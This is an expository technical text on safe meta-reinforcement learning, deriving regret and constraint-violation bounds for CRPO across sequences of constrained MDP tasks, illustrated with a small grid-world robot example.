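# Bounds on regret and constraint violation in safe reinforcement learning across many tasks

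## Constrained decision problems, regret and learning across tasks

Safe meta-reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program uses its experience of earlier decision problems to solve a new one quickly, while keeping some measure of harm below a limit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts step by step, receives rewards and improves its behaviour by trial and error, usually on one problem and considering only the reward. A warehouse robot must also avoid colliding with people, and it rarely faces the same floor plan twice. The theory tries to bound how much reward the learner loses compared with the best permitted behaviour, and how far it exceeds its limits, over a long series of such problems.

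### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual model of a single problem is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for the next state given the present state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $r$, one or more cost functions $c_1,\dots,c_p$, a limit $d_i$ for each cost, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to each action in each state. Its expected discounted reward and costs are

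$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=0}^{\infty}\gamma^h r(s_h,a_h)\Big],\qquad J_{c_i}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=0}^{\infty}\gamma^h c_i(s_h,a_h)\Big],$$

and the problem is to maximise $J_r(\pi)$ subject to $J_{c_i}(\pi)\le d_i$ for every $i$. Costs are bad, in other words, and the expected discounted cost must be at most the limit. Some authors write a utility that must stay above a floor instead; a change of sign on both sides turns that form into this one.

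A small grid with two rows of three cells illustrates the definitions. A robot starts in the bottom left cell, and the goal is the bottom right cell. The cell between them is a hazard, and the top row has no hazards. Each move always takes the robot to the neighbouring cell it chooses. Moving into the goal earns a reward of 1, after which the robot stays there and receives no further reward. Each time step in the hazard incurs a cost of 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, the straight route yields a reward of 0.9, because the rewarded move is the second and is discounted once, and a cost of 0.9. The detour through the top row takes four moves and yields a reward of $0.9^3=0.729$ and a cost of 0.

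Suppose the limit is 0.09. The robot can then drive straight only some of the time. If it goes right with probability 0.1 and up with probability 0.9, its expected cost is exactly 0.09 and its expected reward is $0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.729=0.7461$. No permitted policy has a higher expected reward. The best policy in a CMDP may therefore have to randomise, which is never necessary in the same problem without the constraint.

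The limit only makes sense on the scale of the discounted total cost, as *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) explains. If each step's cost is at most $c_{\max}$, the discounted total can reach $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 in the grid and would be 100 at $\gamma=0.99$. Many practical tasks instead set a limit on the undiscounted sum of costs over an episode. In the grid, the policy with a discounted cost of 0.09 would have an undiscounted cost of 0.1.

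### An expected cost and a single run

Under the best policy, the robot drives through the hazard in one run out of ten. The policy still satisfies the constraint because the CMDP limits only the expected cost, which is an average over runs. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses separate symbols for the total cost of one run and for its expectation. In the grid, the cost of one run is either 0 or 0.9, and the expectation is 0.09.

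*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing a safety constraint, including stricter ones. A chance constraint limits the probability that the agent ever enters an unsafe state. An almost-sure constraint requires the total cost of a run to stay within the limit with probability one. In the grid, this rules out the straight route altogether and lowers the best reward from 0.7461 to 0.729.

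Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps also limits the probability of harm, because the chance of at least one unsafe step is never larger than that number. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to replace a chance constraint with a more conservative additive one. However, the inequality applies to an undiscounted count. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot certain to enter a hazard at step 20 has an expected discounted cost of only $0.9^{20}\approx0.12$. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds that a suitable choice of cost can make the expected constraint imply the probabilistic one, but that the two are not equivalent.

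*A CMDP-within-online Framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) defines each task's constraint in terms of expected cost. Its guarantees therefore apply to average cost and don't ensure that every run is safe.

### Room to spare

The expected form is appealing partly because it gives cost the same structure as reward. An algorithm can therefore subtract a multiple of cost from reward and maximise $J_r(\pi)-\lambda J_c(\pi)$, with $\lambda\ge0$, by ordinary reinforcement learning. At $\lambda=0.19$ the straight route in the grid is worth $0.9-0.19\times0.9=0.729$, the same as the detour. The two routes must be worth the same if a mixture of them is to be optimal.

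Slater's condition bounds the optimal Lagrange multiplier. It requires some policy $\bar\pi$ that meets every constraint with a margin, meaning $J_{c_i}(\bar\pi)\le d_i-\xi$ for all $i$ and some $\xi>0$. In the grid, the detour has zero constraint cost, so the condition holds with $\xi=0.09$. If the limit were zero, the detour would still be permitted, but no policy would meet the constraint with a margin, so the condition would fail.

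The link between margin and price takes two steps, shown here for one constraint. At the right price $\lambda^*$, the largest value of $J_r(\pi)-\lambda^*(J_c(\pi)-d)$ over all policies equals the reward $J_r(\pi^*)$ of the constrained optimum. The policy $\bar\pi$ cannot exceed that maximum, so $J_r(\bar\pi)+\lambda^*\xi\le J_r(\pi^*)$, and hence

$$\lambda^*\le\frac{J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\bar\pi)}{\xi}.$$

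In the grid, the right-hand side is $0.0171/0.09=0.19$, which equals the multiplier. The multiplier may be very large when the margin is tiny, so bounds that rest on this argument tend to include a factor of $1/\xi$.

### Where a policy spends its time, and how far apart two policies are

The visitation distribution of a policy is the discounted share of time that it spends in each state:

$$\nu^\pi(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{h=0}^{\infty}\gamma^h\Pr(s_h=s\mid\pi).$$

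The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to one. For the best policy in the grid, the start cell has a share of 0.1, the hazard has 0.009, and the goal, where the robot finally stops, has about 0.67. Dividing the hazard's share by $1-\gamma$ gives the expected cost of 0.09 again.

To compare two policies in one state, the literature uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their action probabilities:

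$$D_{KL}(p\,|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

The divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ agree and positive otherwise. In the start cell, the robot can move right or up, and the best policy chooses these moves with probabilities $(0.1,\,0.9)$. If $p$ is this policy and $q$ is an even split, the divergence is $0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)+0.9\ln(0.9/0.5)=-0.161+0.529=0.368$. If $q$ is $(0.2,\,0.8)$ instead, it is only 0.037. Swapping the best policy and the even split changes the divergence from 0.368 to 0.511. If $q$ gives zero probability to a move that $p$ sometimes makes, the divergence is infinite, which will rule out starting policies that never try some action.

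Comparing policies over the whole grid requires averaging their divergence over states, weighted by the optimal policy's visitation distribution. The start cell has weight 0.1, so a divergence of 0.368 there adds 0.037 to the average. Disagreement in cells that the optimal policy never reaches adds nothing.

### Online learning and regret

None of this yet involves more than one problem. The tool for a sequence of problems is online learning, which makes no assumption about how the sequence arises. In each round $t=1,\dots,T$ the learner commits to a decision $x_t$, then sees a loss function $\ell_t$ and pays $\ell_t(x_t)$. Since an adversary may choose the losses, no learner can promise a small total. It can promise a small regret, the excess over the best single decision in hindsight:

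$$\text{Regret}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(x_t)-\min_{u}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(u).$$

If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average excess per round goes to zero.

Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, introduces regret with a guessing game. In each round, an adversary picks a number $y_t$ between 0 and 1, and the player guesses $x_t$ and incurs a loss of $(x_t-y_t)^2$. Regret is the player's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed guess in hindsight, which is the mean of all the numbers. A player who always guesses the mean of the numbers so far has regret of at most $4+4\ln T$ after $T$ rounds, whatever numbers the adversary picks, because each new number moves the running mean by an amount of order $1/t$, and the sum of these shifts grows logarithmically in $T$.

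The general method is online gradient descent, which Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, credits to Zinkevich. After each round the learner takes a step of size $\eta$ against the gradient of the loss it has just seen and, if that leads outside the permitted set, moves to the nearest permitted point. The argument for its regret bound is short. Let the set have diameter $B$, let the gradients have length at most $G$, and let $u$ be any fixed decision. Expanding the squared distance from $x_{t+1}$ to $u$, and using convexity, gives

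$$\ell_t(x_t)-\ell_t(u)\le\frac{\|x_t-u\|^2-\|x_{t+1}-u\|^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta G^2}{2}.$$

A round in which the learner does much worse than $u$ therefore moves it closer to $u$, and its starting distance limits how much closer it can get. Summing over $T$ rounds cancels the intermediate distances and bounds the regret by $B^2/(2\eta)+\eta G^2T/2$. Increasing the step size $\eta$ shrinks the first term but enlarges the second, and $\eta=B/(G\sqrt T)$ balances them to give a bound of $BG\sqrt T$. If the step size in round $t$ is instead $B/(G\sqrt t)$, the learner need not know $T$ in advance, and Hazan obtains a bound of $\tfrac32BG\sqrt T$. He also shows that no algorithm can improve on the order $\sqrt T$ for convex losses in general, even when the losses come from one fixed distribution.

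Better rates require losses with more curvature. A loss is $\mu$-strongly convex if it lies above each of its tangents by at least $\tfrac{\mu}{2}$ times the squared distance from the point of contact. For such losses, online gradient descent with step sizes $1/(\mu t)$ has regret of at most $\frac{G^2}{2\mu}(1+\ln T)$. The squared loss in the guessing game is strongly convex, and the running mean is exactly online gradient descent with these step sizes. With all constants equal to one, after 10,000 rounds the earlier bound for general convex losses is 150 and the bound for strongly convex losses is about 5.

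The regret used so far, called static regret, compares the learner with one fixed decision $u$. Dynamic regret replaces $u$ with a sequence $u_1,\dots,u_T$ that may change every round, which is a much harder standard. Suppose the adversary in the guessing game tosses a coin each round and plays 0 or 1. A player who always guesses one half has a total loss of $T/4$ and almost no static regret, but a comparator that follows the coin has no loss. No player can expect a total loss below $T/4$ here, so sublinear dynamic regret is impossible in general, as *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2018) notes. Bounds therefore depend on how much the comparator moves, commonly measured by the path length $P=\sum_{t\ge2}\|u_t-u_{t-1}\|$. Orabona shows that online gradient descent with steps of order $1/\sqrt T$ has dynamic regret of order $(1+P)\sqrt T$, and that running several step sizes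 in parallel reduces this to roughly $\sqrt{(1+P)T}$ without knowledge of $P$.

### A starting point learned from earlier tasks

Meta-learning here means choosing a starting point for later learning. A within-task learner improves a policy by small updates, so the policy it reaches after a fixed number of updates depends on the initial policy. An outer learner can use the tasks already solved to choose that initial policy.

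This gives two nested loops. At the start of task $t$, the outer learner supplies a starting policy $\pi_{t,0}$ and a step size. The within-task learner then makes $M$ updates and returns a policy $\hat\pi_t$. For this inner loop, Khattar and colleagues use CRPO, which raises reward while the constraints hold and otherwise lowers a cost that exceeds its limit. The outer learner treats the whole task as one round of online learning, computes a loss for the starting policy, and adjusts that policy for task $t+1$. After $T$ tasks, the inner loop has made $MT$ updates and the outer loop has completed $T$ rounds.

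The obvious outer loss would be the reward lost and the limits broken. But these are not convex in the policy, and the theory of online gradient descent does not apply to them. Khattar and colleagues take as the loss an upper bound on both, in which the starting policy appears only through its KL divergence from the task's optimal policy. The outer learner competes with the best fixed starting policy, a static comparator, although success on each task still means coming close to that task's own optimum $\pi_t^*$. They define that success by two averages, the task-averaged optimality gap and the task-averaged constraint violation:

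$$\bar R_0=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(J_{t,r}(\pi_t^*)-\mathbb{E}\big[J_{t,r}(\hat\pi_t)\big]\Big),\qquad \bar R_i=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[J_{t,c_i}(\hat\pi_t)\big]-d_{t,i}\Big).$$

The terms are signed, so a task that finishes 0.09 under its limit cancels one that finishes 0.09 over. The gap can be negative. For example, a robot that always drives through the hazard collects 0.9, more than the permitted maximum of 0.7461. Neither number means much without the other. Both measure only the returned policy, whereas Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments*, counts learning as safe only if the constraints hold during learning as well as in deployment.

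Whether earlier tasks help depends on what the tasks have in common. In a series of grids that differ only in their limits, 0.045, 0.09 and 0.18, the best probabilities of driving straight are 5, 10 and 20 per cent. A learner that starts at 12 per cent has little to correct in any of them. For the middle task, the divergence in the start cell is 0.002, against 0.368 from an even split. If the hazard then moves to the top row, driving straight incurs no cost and is always right. The same starting policy is now at a divergence of 2.12 from the optimum, against 0.69 for the even split, so the learner is worse off than if it had no experience. Khattar and colleagues summarise the similarity of a set of tasks in a number $D^*$, which is small when one starting policy lies close to all the optimal ones. The question is whether one can prove that similarity among earlier tasks reduces a learner's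 regret and constraint violation on later ones, and by how much.

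## The single-task guarantee and its dependence on the starting policy

Earlier tasks can help a learner only if its guarantee on a new task improves when it starts from a better policy. In *CRPO*, Xu, Liang and Lan (2020) proposed such a learner, constraint-rectified policy optimization, which needs no Lagrange multiplier. They proved that it approaches the best permitted policy from any starting policy, even one that violates the constraints.

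### How CRPO solves one task

The policy has one adjustable parameter for each state-action pair, and a softmax function turns the parameters for each state into action probabilities. Every action therefore keeps a positive probability, however small.

An update begins with policy evaluation, which estimates the action value $Q^i_m(s,a)$, the expected discounted reward or cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the current policy $\pi_m$. Xu and colleagues use temporal-difference learning, which runs the policy and adjusts each estimate towards the observed reward or cost plus the discounted estimate at the next state. Averaging the action values over starting states and actions gives the expected costs $J_{c_i}(\pi_m)$.

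The algorithm then tests whether $J_{c_i}(\pi_m)\le d_i+\eta$ for every cost, where $\eta>0$ is a tolerance. If every cost passes, it adds $\pi_m$ to a list of accepted policies and takes one step to raise the reward. Otherwise, it picks any cost that failed and takes one step to lower it. Both are natural-gradient steps, which rescale the ordinary gradient according to how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. For a softmax policy, this amounts to a multiplicative rule,

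$$\pi_{m+1}(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_m(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(\pm\alpha\,Q^i_m(s,a)/(1-\gamma)\big)}{Z_m(s)},$$

with a plus sign for reward and a minus sign for cost. Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $Z_m(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. After $M$ updates, the algorithm draws the returned policy $\hat\pi$ uniformly at random from the accepted list.

In the grid from the previous section, the cost limit is 0.09. Suppose the robot already moves correctly everywhere except in the start cell, where it goes right or up with equal probability. Its expected cost is 0.45. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\eta=0.02$, a policy passes if its cost is at most 0.11, so the first update lowers cost. Going right has a cost value of 0.9 and going up has a cost value of 0, so the update multiplies the odds of going right by $e^{-0.45}\approx0.64$. The cost falls to 0.35, then to 0.26, 0.19, 0.13 and 0.086, so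 the sixth policy is the first to pass.

From then on, CRPO switches between reward and cost updates. A reward update multiplies the odds of going right by only 1.09, because the straight route is worth 0.171 more than the detour. After a few of these updates the cost exceeds 0.11, and one cost update brings it back to about 0.08. In the long run, CRPO makes 0.19 cost updates for every reward update. This is the ratio of 0.171 to 0.9, and it equals the optimal Lagrange multiplier for this grid, so CRPO reaches the right trade-off through how often it makes each kind of update.

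Primal-dual methods store the multiplier and adjust it gradually, so they may keep penalising a cost for some time after it has fallen below its limit. Xu and colleagues compared CRPO with a tuned primal-dual method on two simulated control problems, Cartpole and Acrobot, with ten random seeds. The costs fell below their limits much sooner under CRPO and then stayed close to those limits.

### The bound and its proof

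Khattar and colleagues simplify the analysis by assuming exact action values, and scale rewards and costs to lie between 0 and 1. Let $D_m=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\nu^*}[D_{KL}(\pi^*|\pi_m)]$ be the divergence of the task's optimal policy from the policy after $m$ updates, averaged over the states that the optimal policy visits. With $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and a suitable tolerance, the guarantee for one task is

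$$J_r(\pi^*)-\mathbb{E}[J_r(\hat\pi)]\;\le\;\frac{2D_0}{\alpha M}+\frac{4\alpha|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

The same right-hand side bounds $\mathbb{E}[J_{c_i}(\hat\pi)]-d_i$ for every cost. The starting policy $\pi_0$ enters only through $D_0$.

The proof follows the progress of $D_m$. Taking logarithms in the multiplicative rule and averaging under the optimal policy shows how much closer a reward update brings the learner to $\pi^*$. The performance difference lemma, a standard identity, expresses the gap in reward between two policies through the action values of one of them. Combining the two gives

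$$\alpha\big(J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\pi_m)\big)=D_m-D_{m+1}+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\nu^*}\Big[\ln Z_m(s)-\frac{\alpha V_m(s)}{1-\gamma}\Big],$$

where $V_m(s)$ is the expected reward from state $s$ under $\pi_m$. Xu and colleagues bound the last term by $2\alpha^2|S||A|/(1-\gamma)^3$. The result has the same form as the inequality for online gradient descent, with divergence in place of squared distance. For an update on cost $i$, the same bound holds with $J_{c_i}(\pi_m)-J_{c_i}(\pi^*)$ on the left.

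The printed proof of that bound omits a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ near the end, when it converts the parameter step into action values. The bound still holds in all but tiny problems. Hoeffding's lemma, which limits the average exponential of a bounded quantity, gives a remainder of at most $\alpha^2/\big(8(1-\gamma)^4\big)$. This is no larger than the printed term when $|S||A|\ge1/\big(16(1-\gamma)\big)$, which requires at least seven state-action pairs at $\gamma=0.99$.

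Summing over all $M$ updates cancels the intermediate divergences. A cost update only takes place when the chosen cost exceeds $d_i+\eta$, and the optimal policy's cost is at most $d_i$, so each of these updates contributes more than $\alpha\eta$ to the left-hand side. Let $M_c$ be the number of cost updates. After division by $\alpha M$, the sum becomes

$$\frac1M\sum_{\text{accepted }m}\big(J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\pi_m)\big)+\eta\,\frac{M_c}{M}\;\le\;B,\qquad B=\frac{D_0}{\alpha M}+\frac{2\alpha|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

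Khattar and colleagues take this inequality from Xu and colleagues and require $\eta\ge2B$. At the smallest allowed value, $\eta=2B$, the algorithm must accept at least one policy, because otherwise $M_c=M$ and the inequality would give $\eta\le B$, which is false. If the accepted policies fell short of the optimal reward by more than $\eta$ on average, the left-hand side would exceed $\eta$, again contradicting the inequality. The expected shortfall of a policy drawn at random from the list is therefore at most $\eta=2B$, the bound stated above.

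The constraint bound follows directly from the test, since every accepted policy has passed it and so has a cost of at most $d_i+\eta$. (In Khattar and colleagues' lemma, this claim appears with the optimal policy's cost in place of the limit and the sign reversed, evidently by mistake.) The cost bound therefore holds for every draw, not just on average over draws as the reward bound does.

Estimating action values from samples adds further terms to the bounds. Xu and colleagues still show that the shortfall and the violation are of order $1/\sqrt M$ with high probability, provided that each evaluation runs for a number of steps roughly proportional to $M$. Reaching an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ updates and $\varepsilon^{-4}$ steps of interaction in total.

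### What a closer starting policy is worth

The first term of the bound falls as the step size grows and the second rises. They balance at

$$\alpha=\sqrt{\frac{(1-\gamma)^3D_0}{2|S||A|M}},\qquad\text{which gives a bound of}\qquad 4\sqrt2\,\sqrt{\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3}}\,\sqrt{\frac{D_0}{M}}.$$

Both the shortfall in reward and the constraint violation are therefore bounded by a multiple of $\sqrt{D_0/M}$. Reducing the divergence $D_0$ to a quarter of its value halves the bound, and so does making four times as many updates $M$.

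If two starting policies in the grid match the optimum everywhere except the start cell, replacing an even split there with a 0.2 probability of going right cuts $D_0$ to about a tenth of its value. This lowers the bound by a factor of about 3.2, or gives the same guarantee with a tenth of the updates.

This gain depends on choosing the step size to suit the starting policy. Xu and colleagues use $\alpha=(1-\gamma)^{3/2}/\sqrt{|S||A|M}$, which does not depend on $D_0$. With this step size and exact action values, the bound is $(2D_0+4)\sqrt{|S||A|}\,\big/\,\big((1-\gamma)^{3/2}\sqrt M\big)$. Moving to the closer starting policy in the grid would lower this bound by less than 2 per cent. Even if the learner started at the optimum, the constant 4 would remain, because large steps can move the learner away from the optimum. The outer learner therefore chooses a step size as well as a starting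 policy.

### Violations during learning

The constraint bound applies only to the returned policy. It doesn't cover the policies that the algorithm rejects, although the robot has to run them to estimate their action values. In the grid example, the bound excludes the first five policies, whose costs range from 0.13 to 0.45 against a limit of 0.09.

The summed inequality also bounds the number of such policies. If the accepted policies collect no more reward in total than the optimum would, the first term is at least zero, so $\eta M_c/M\le B$. Setting $\eta=2B$ gives $M_c\le M/2$, so up to half of all updates may start from a policy that exceeds some limit by more than $\eta$.

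The factor of two in the tolerance is needed only for this count. The two main bounds can be proved with any $\eta$ above $B$, but if $\eta$ is only slightly above $B$, nearly every update could be a cost update. With $\eta=kB$, at most a fraction $1/k$ of the updates are cost updates. A larger tolerance allows fewer cost updates but weakens the guarantee on the returned policy.

The share can exceed one half if the accepted policies collect more reward than the optimum, which is possible because each may exceed the limit by up to $\eta$. With a single constraint, the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$ caps this extra reward at $\lambda^*\eta$ per accepted policy. Substituting that into the summed inequality gives

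$$\frac{M_c}{M}\;\le\;\frac{\tfrac12+\lambda^*}{1+\lambda^*}.$$

The share is at most 58 per cent for the grid's multiplier of 0.19, but it could reach 95 per cent for a multiplier of 10. Since $\lambda^*$ may be as large as the order of $1/\xi$, the learner may have to spend most of its updates outside the limits on a task with little slack.

The same proof also bounds the severity of the violations, which a count doesn't measure. If the sum keeps the actual excess of each cost update instead of replacing it with $\eta$, then, for one constraint and a non-negative reward term, the excesses of the rejected policies add up to at most $MB$. At the best step size, this bound grows like $\sqrt{D_0M}$. The average excess per update therefore goes to zero as learning continues, while the accumulated excess may keep growing. A closer starting policy reduces the bounds on both, so experience from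 earlier tasks should also make learning safer, although it doesn't guarantee that any particular update is safe.

### A tolerance that depends on the answer

The condition $\eta\ge2B$ hides a difficulty, because $B$ contains $D_0$, the divergence of the optimal policy from the starting policy. The learner needs $\eta$ before its first update, when it doesn't know the optimal policy. Xu and colleagues' main theorem gives the tolerance only up to a constant. Their appendix gives it in full as

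$$\eta=\frac{2\sqrt{|S||A|}}{(1-\gamma)^{3/2}\sqrt M}\Big(3+D_0+3c_{\max}+c_{\max}^2\Big),$$

where $c_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward or cost in one step. The unknown divergence appears here as well.

A learner could replace $D_0$ with an upper bound. If the starting policy gives every action a probability of at least $\varrho$, no policy's divergence from it can exceed $\ln(1/\varrho)$. This bound is safe but may be very loose. For the policy that goes right with probability 0.2, the worst case in the start cell is $\ln 5\approx1.61$, while the true divergence is 0.037. Even with the step size that minimizes it, a tolerance based on the worst case would be six to seven times as large as one based on the true divergence. For an even split, the worst case is only $\ln2\approx0.69$. Moving the starting policy towards the optima of earlier tasks can therefore raise the worst-case tolerance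 while lowering the true one.

If the tolerance is too small, the proof no longer applies, and the algorithm may finish with no accepted policy to return. If it is too large, the returned policy may exceed its limits by more than necessary. The problem may be milder in practice, since Xu and colleagues obtained almost identical learning curves on Acrobot with tolerances of 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10. However, those experiments used neural networks and a different policy optimiser, trust region policy optimization, so they don't test the condition in the tabular theorem.

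### Single-task methods that avoid violations

Running CRPO against the tighter limit $d_i-\eta$ removes the tolerance from the returned policy, keeping its cost within $d_i$. If some policy $\bar\pi$ has a margin $\xi\ge\eta$, the tighter limit lowers the best achievable reward by at most $(\eta/\xi)\big(J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\bar\pi)\big)$, because the learner could mix $\pi^*$ with a share $\eta/\xi$ of $\bar\pi$. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) similarly plans against a slightly loosened limit when small violations are acceptable and a tightened one when they are not. With both algorithms, the policies tried during learning can still violate the original limit.

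*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that safe exploration requires more initial knowledge, often a policy that already satisfies the constraints. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) adds to the reward a multiple of the logarithm of each constraint's remaining slack. The logarithm goes to negative infinity as the slack approaches zero, so the policy stays within the constraints as it nears their boundary, provided that the steps are small enough. *DOPE* (2021) adds a penalty to the estimated cost of actions the learner has seldom tried, and the learner runs a policy only if this pessimistic estimate of its cost is acceptable. A bonus added to the reward keeps the learner exploring. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) presents an improved version, DOPE+, which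 has zero violation and regret of order $H^{2.5}|S|\sqrt{|A|N}/\xi_0$ over $N$ episodes of $H$ steps, where $\xi_0$ is the margin by which the known safe policy satisfies the constraints.

That dependence on $\xi_0$ makes the regret bound large if the known policy is only barely safe. Zuo and Stradi (2026) reduce it in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*. In each episode, their algorithm chooses at random between the known policy and a new candidate. For example, if the limit is 0.09, the known policy's cost is 0 and the candidate's cost could be as high as 0.45, the algorithm follows the known policy with probability 0.8, which keeps the expected cost within the limit. It uses these mixtures to find a policy with at least half the largest possible margin $\xi$, which then replaces the known policy as the fallback. With high probability, the expected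 cost stays within its limit in every episode and the regret is of order $\sqrt N/\xi+1/(\xi_0\xi)$, even if an adversary changes the rewards. They also prove that no safe algorithm can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. With $\xi_0=0.01$, $\xi=0.5$ and a million episodes, this expression is 2,200, compared with 100,000 for $\sqrt N/\xi_0$.

Without a known safe policy, some violation remains. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi et al., 2026) limits the cost of every step and adds up the excesses without letting steps below the limit offset steps above it. The total violation grows in proportion to $\sqrt N$ in the worst case, and far more slowly if a fixed gap separates safe costs from unsafe ones. The paper's regret bound depends on the initial policy's safety margin, whereas CRPO's bound depends on the initial policy's divergence from the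 optimum, which an outer learner can reduce by online learning.

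## Learning a starting policy when each task's optimum is revealed

Khodak, Balcan and Talwalkar (2019) developed the technique an outer learner uses to reduce the divergence $D_0$ from task to task. *Provable Guarantees for Gradient-Based Meta-Learning* presented it for tasks without states or constraints, and it was later used in safe reinforcement learning.

### Online learning on upper bounds

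In their setting, each task is itself an online learning problem of $m$ rounds, with convex losses whose gradients have length at most $G$. If online gradient descent starts at $\phi$ and uses step size $\eta$, its regret on task $t$ is at most

$$U_t(\phi,\eta)=\frac{\|\theta_t^*-\phi\|^2}{2\eta}+\eta G^2m,$$

where $\theta_t^*$ is the best fixed decision for that task in hindsight. The true regret depends on $\phi$ in a complicated way, but this upper bound is a simple quadratic. The outer learner can compute it as soon as it knows $\theta_t^*$, and it takes $U_t$ as its loss for round $t$.

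The learner then starts each task at the mean of the earlier tasks' optima. As in the guessing game, the running mean has regret of order $\ln T$, so the average regret per task approaches that of starting every task at the overall mean. With the best step size, that is $\sqrt2\,GV\sqrt m$, where $V$ is the root-mean-square distance of the optima from their mean. A learner without experience has to allow for an optimum anywhere in the permitted set, so its bound has the set's diameter in place of $V$.

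More tasks remove only the regret that comes from having to find the mean. The average regret doesn't go to zero as $T$ grows, because it compares the learner with each task's own optimum. Khodak and colleagues also prove that if all the optima lie in a ball of diameter $b$, in three or more dimensions, an adversary can force an average regret of $Gb\sqrt m/4$ on any learner. Even the crude strategy of starting each task at the previous task's optimum comes within a constant factor of this lower bound.

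The same paper includes a test of whether real tasks are this similar, using 812 tasks of matching sentences to one of four Wikipedia pages. With 32 training examples per page, the optimal parameters all fitted into a set of radius 0.32 inside a unit ball.

The main theorem of that paper measures similarity by the largest distance between any two optima, which makes it sensitive to outliers. If 99 tasks share an optimum and one lies at distance 1, the largest distance is 1, while $V$ is only about 0.1. In a second paper, Khodak, Balcan and Talwalkar (2019), in *Adaptive Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Methods*, replaced the largest distance with the average one. They also gave the method a general form and a name, average regret-upper-bound analysis (ARUBA). Suppose a within-task algorithm has adjustable settings $x$, and its regret $R_t(x)$ on task $t$ has an upper bound $U_t(x)$. Then

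$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T R_t(x_t)\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T U_t(x_t)\;\le\;\min_x\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T U_t(x)+\frac{\text{Regret}_T}{T},$$

where $\text{Regret}_T$ bounds the outer learner's regret on the losses $U_1,\dots,U_T$. The first inequality needs only a valid upper bound for each task, and the second is the definition of regret. The task itself need not be convex, as long as some online learner can handle $U_t$, so the method also works for CMDPs. On the other hand, the outer learner improves the bound, and its actual performance improves only to the extent that the bound reflects it.

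ARUBA also works with any Bregman divergence, not just squared distance. This family of distance-like measures includes the KL divergence in the CRPO bound.

### The bound for a sequence of constrained tasks

Khattar and colleagues apply this method to CRPO. For task $t$, let

$$f_t(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\nu_t^*}\big[D_{KL}(\pi_t^*\,|\,\phi)\big]$$

be the single-task divergence $D_0$ for a learner that starts from $\phi$. They define the similarity of the $T$ tasks by

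$$D^{*2}=\min_\phi\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(\phi).$$

Their Lemma 1 covers an ideal case. After each task, an oracle reveals the optimal policy $\pi_t^*$ and its visitation distribution $\nu_t^*$ to the outer learner, which also knows $D^*$ from the outset. Under these conditions, the task-averaged optimality gap $\bar R_0$ and every task-averaged constraint violation $\bar R_i$ are at most of order

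$$\frac{1}{\sqrt M}\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{T}+D^{*2}}.$$

The proof begins by averaging the CRPO bounds over the tasks, with the same step size $\alpha$ for all of them:

$$\bar R_i\;\le\;\frac{2}{\alpha M}\cdot\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(\pi_{t,0})+\frac{4\alpha|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3},\qquad i=0,1,\dots,p.$$

Let $\phi^*$ be the starting policy that attains the minimum in $D^{*2}$. Adding and subtracting its loss splits the average divergence in two:

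$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(\pi_{t,0})=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\big(f_t(\pi_{t,0})-f_t(\phi^*)\big)+D^{*2}.$$

The sum on the right is the outer learner's regret. If every $f_t$ is $\mu_\pi$-strongly convex with gradients of length at most $L_g$, online gradient descent keeps this regret below $L_g^2(1+\ln T)/\mu_\pi$. (Half of that would do, by the bound for strongly convex losses in the first section.) The average divergence is then at most

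$$X=\frac{L_g^2(1+\ln T)}{\mu_\pi T}+D^{*2}.$$

It remains to choose $\alpha$. The bound now has the same form as for a single task, with $X$ in place of $D_0$, so the same choice of step size, which makes its two terms equal, gives

$$\bar R_i\;\le\;\sqrt{32}\,\sqrt{\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3}}\,\sqrt{\frac XM}.$$

Khattar and colleagues print $\sqrt8$ here, but this is the value of only one term. The correct constant is twice as large, which doesn't change the order of the bound.

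If all tasks have the same optimal policy, $D^*$ is zero and the bound goes to zero as $T$ grows, even if the number of updates per task stays fixed. Otherwise, the bound levels off at a multiple of $D^*/\sqrt M$. After that, adding tasks barely lowers it, and only more updates within each task can reduce it further.

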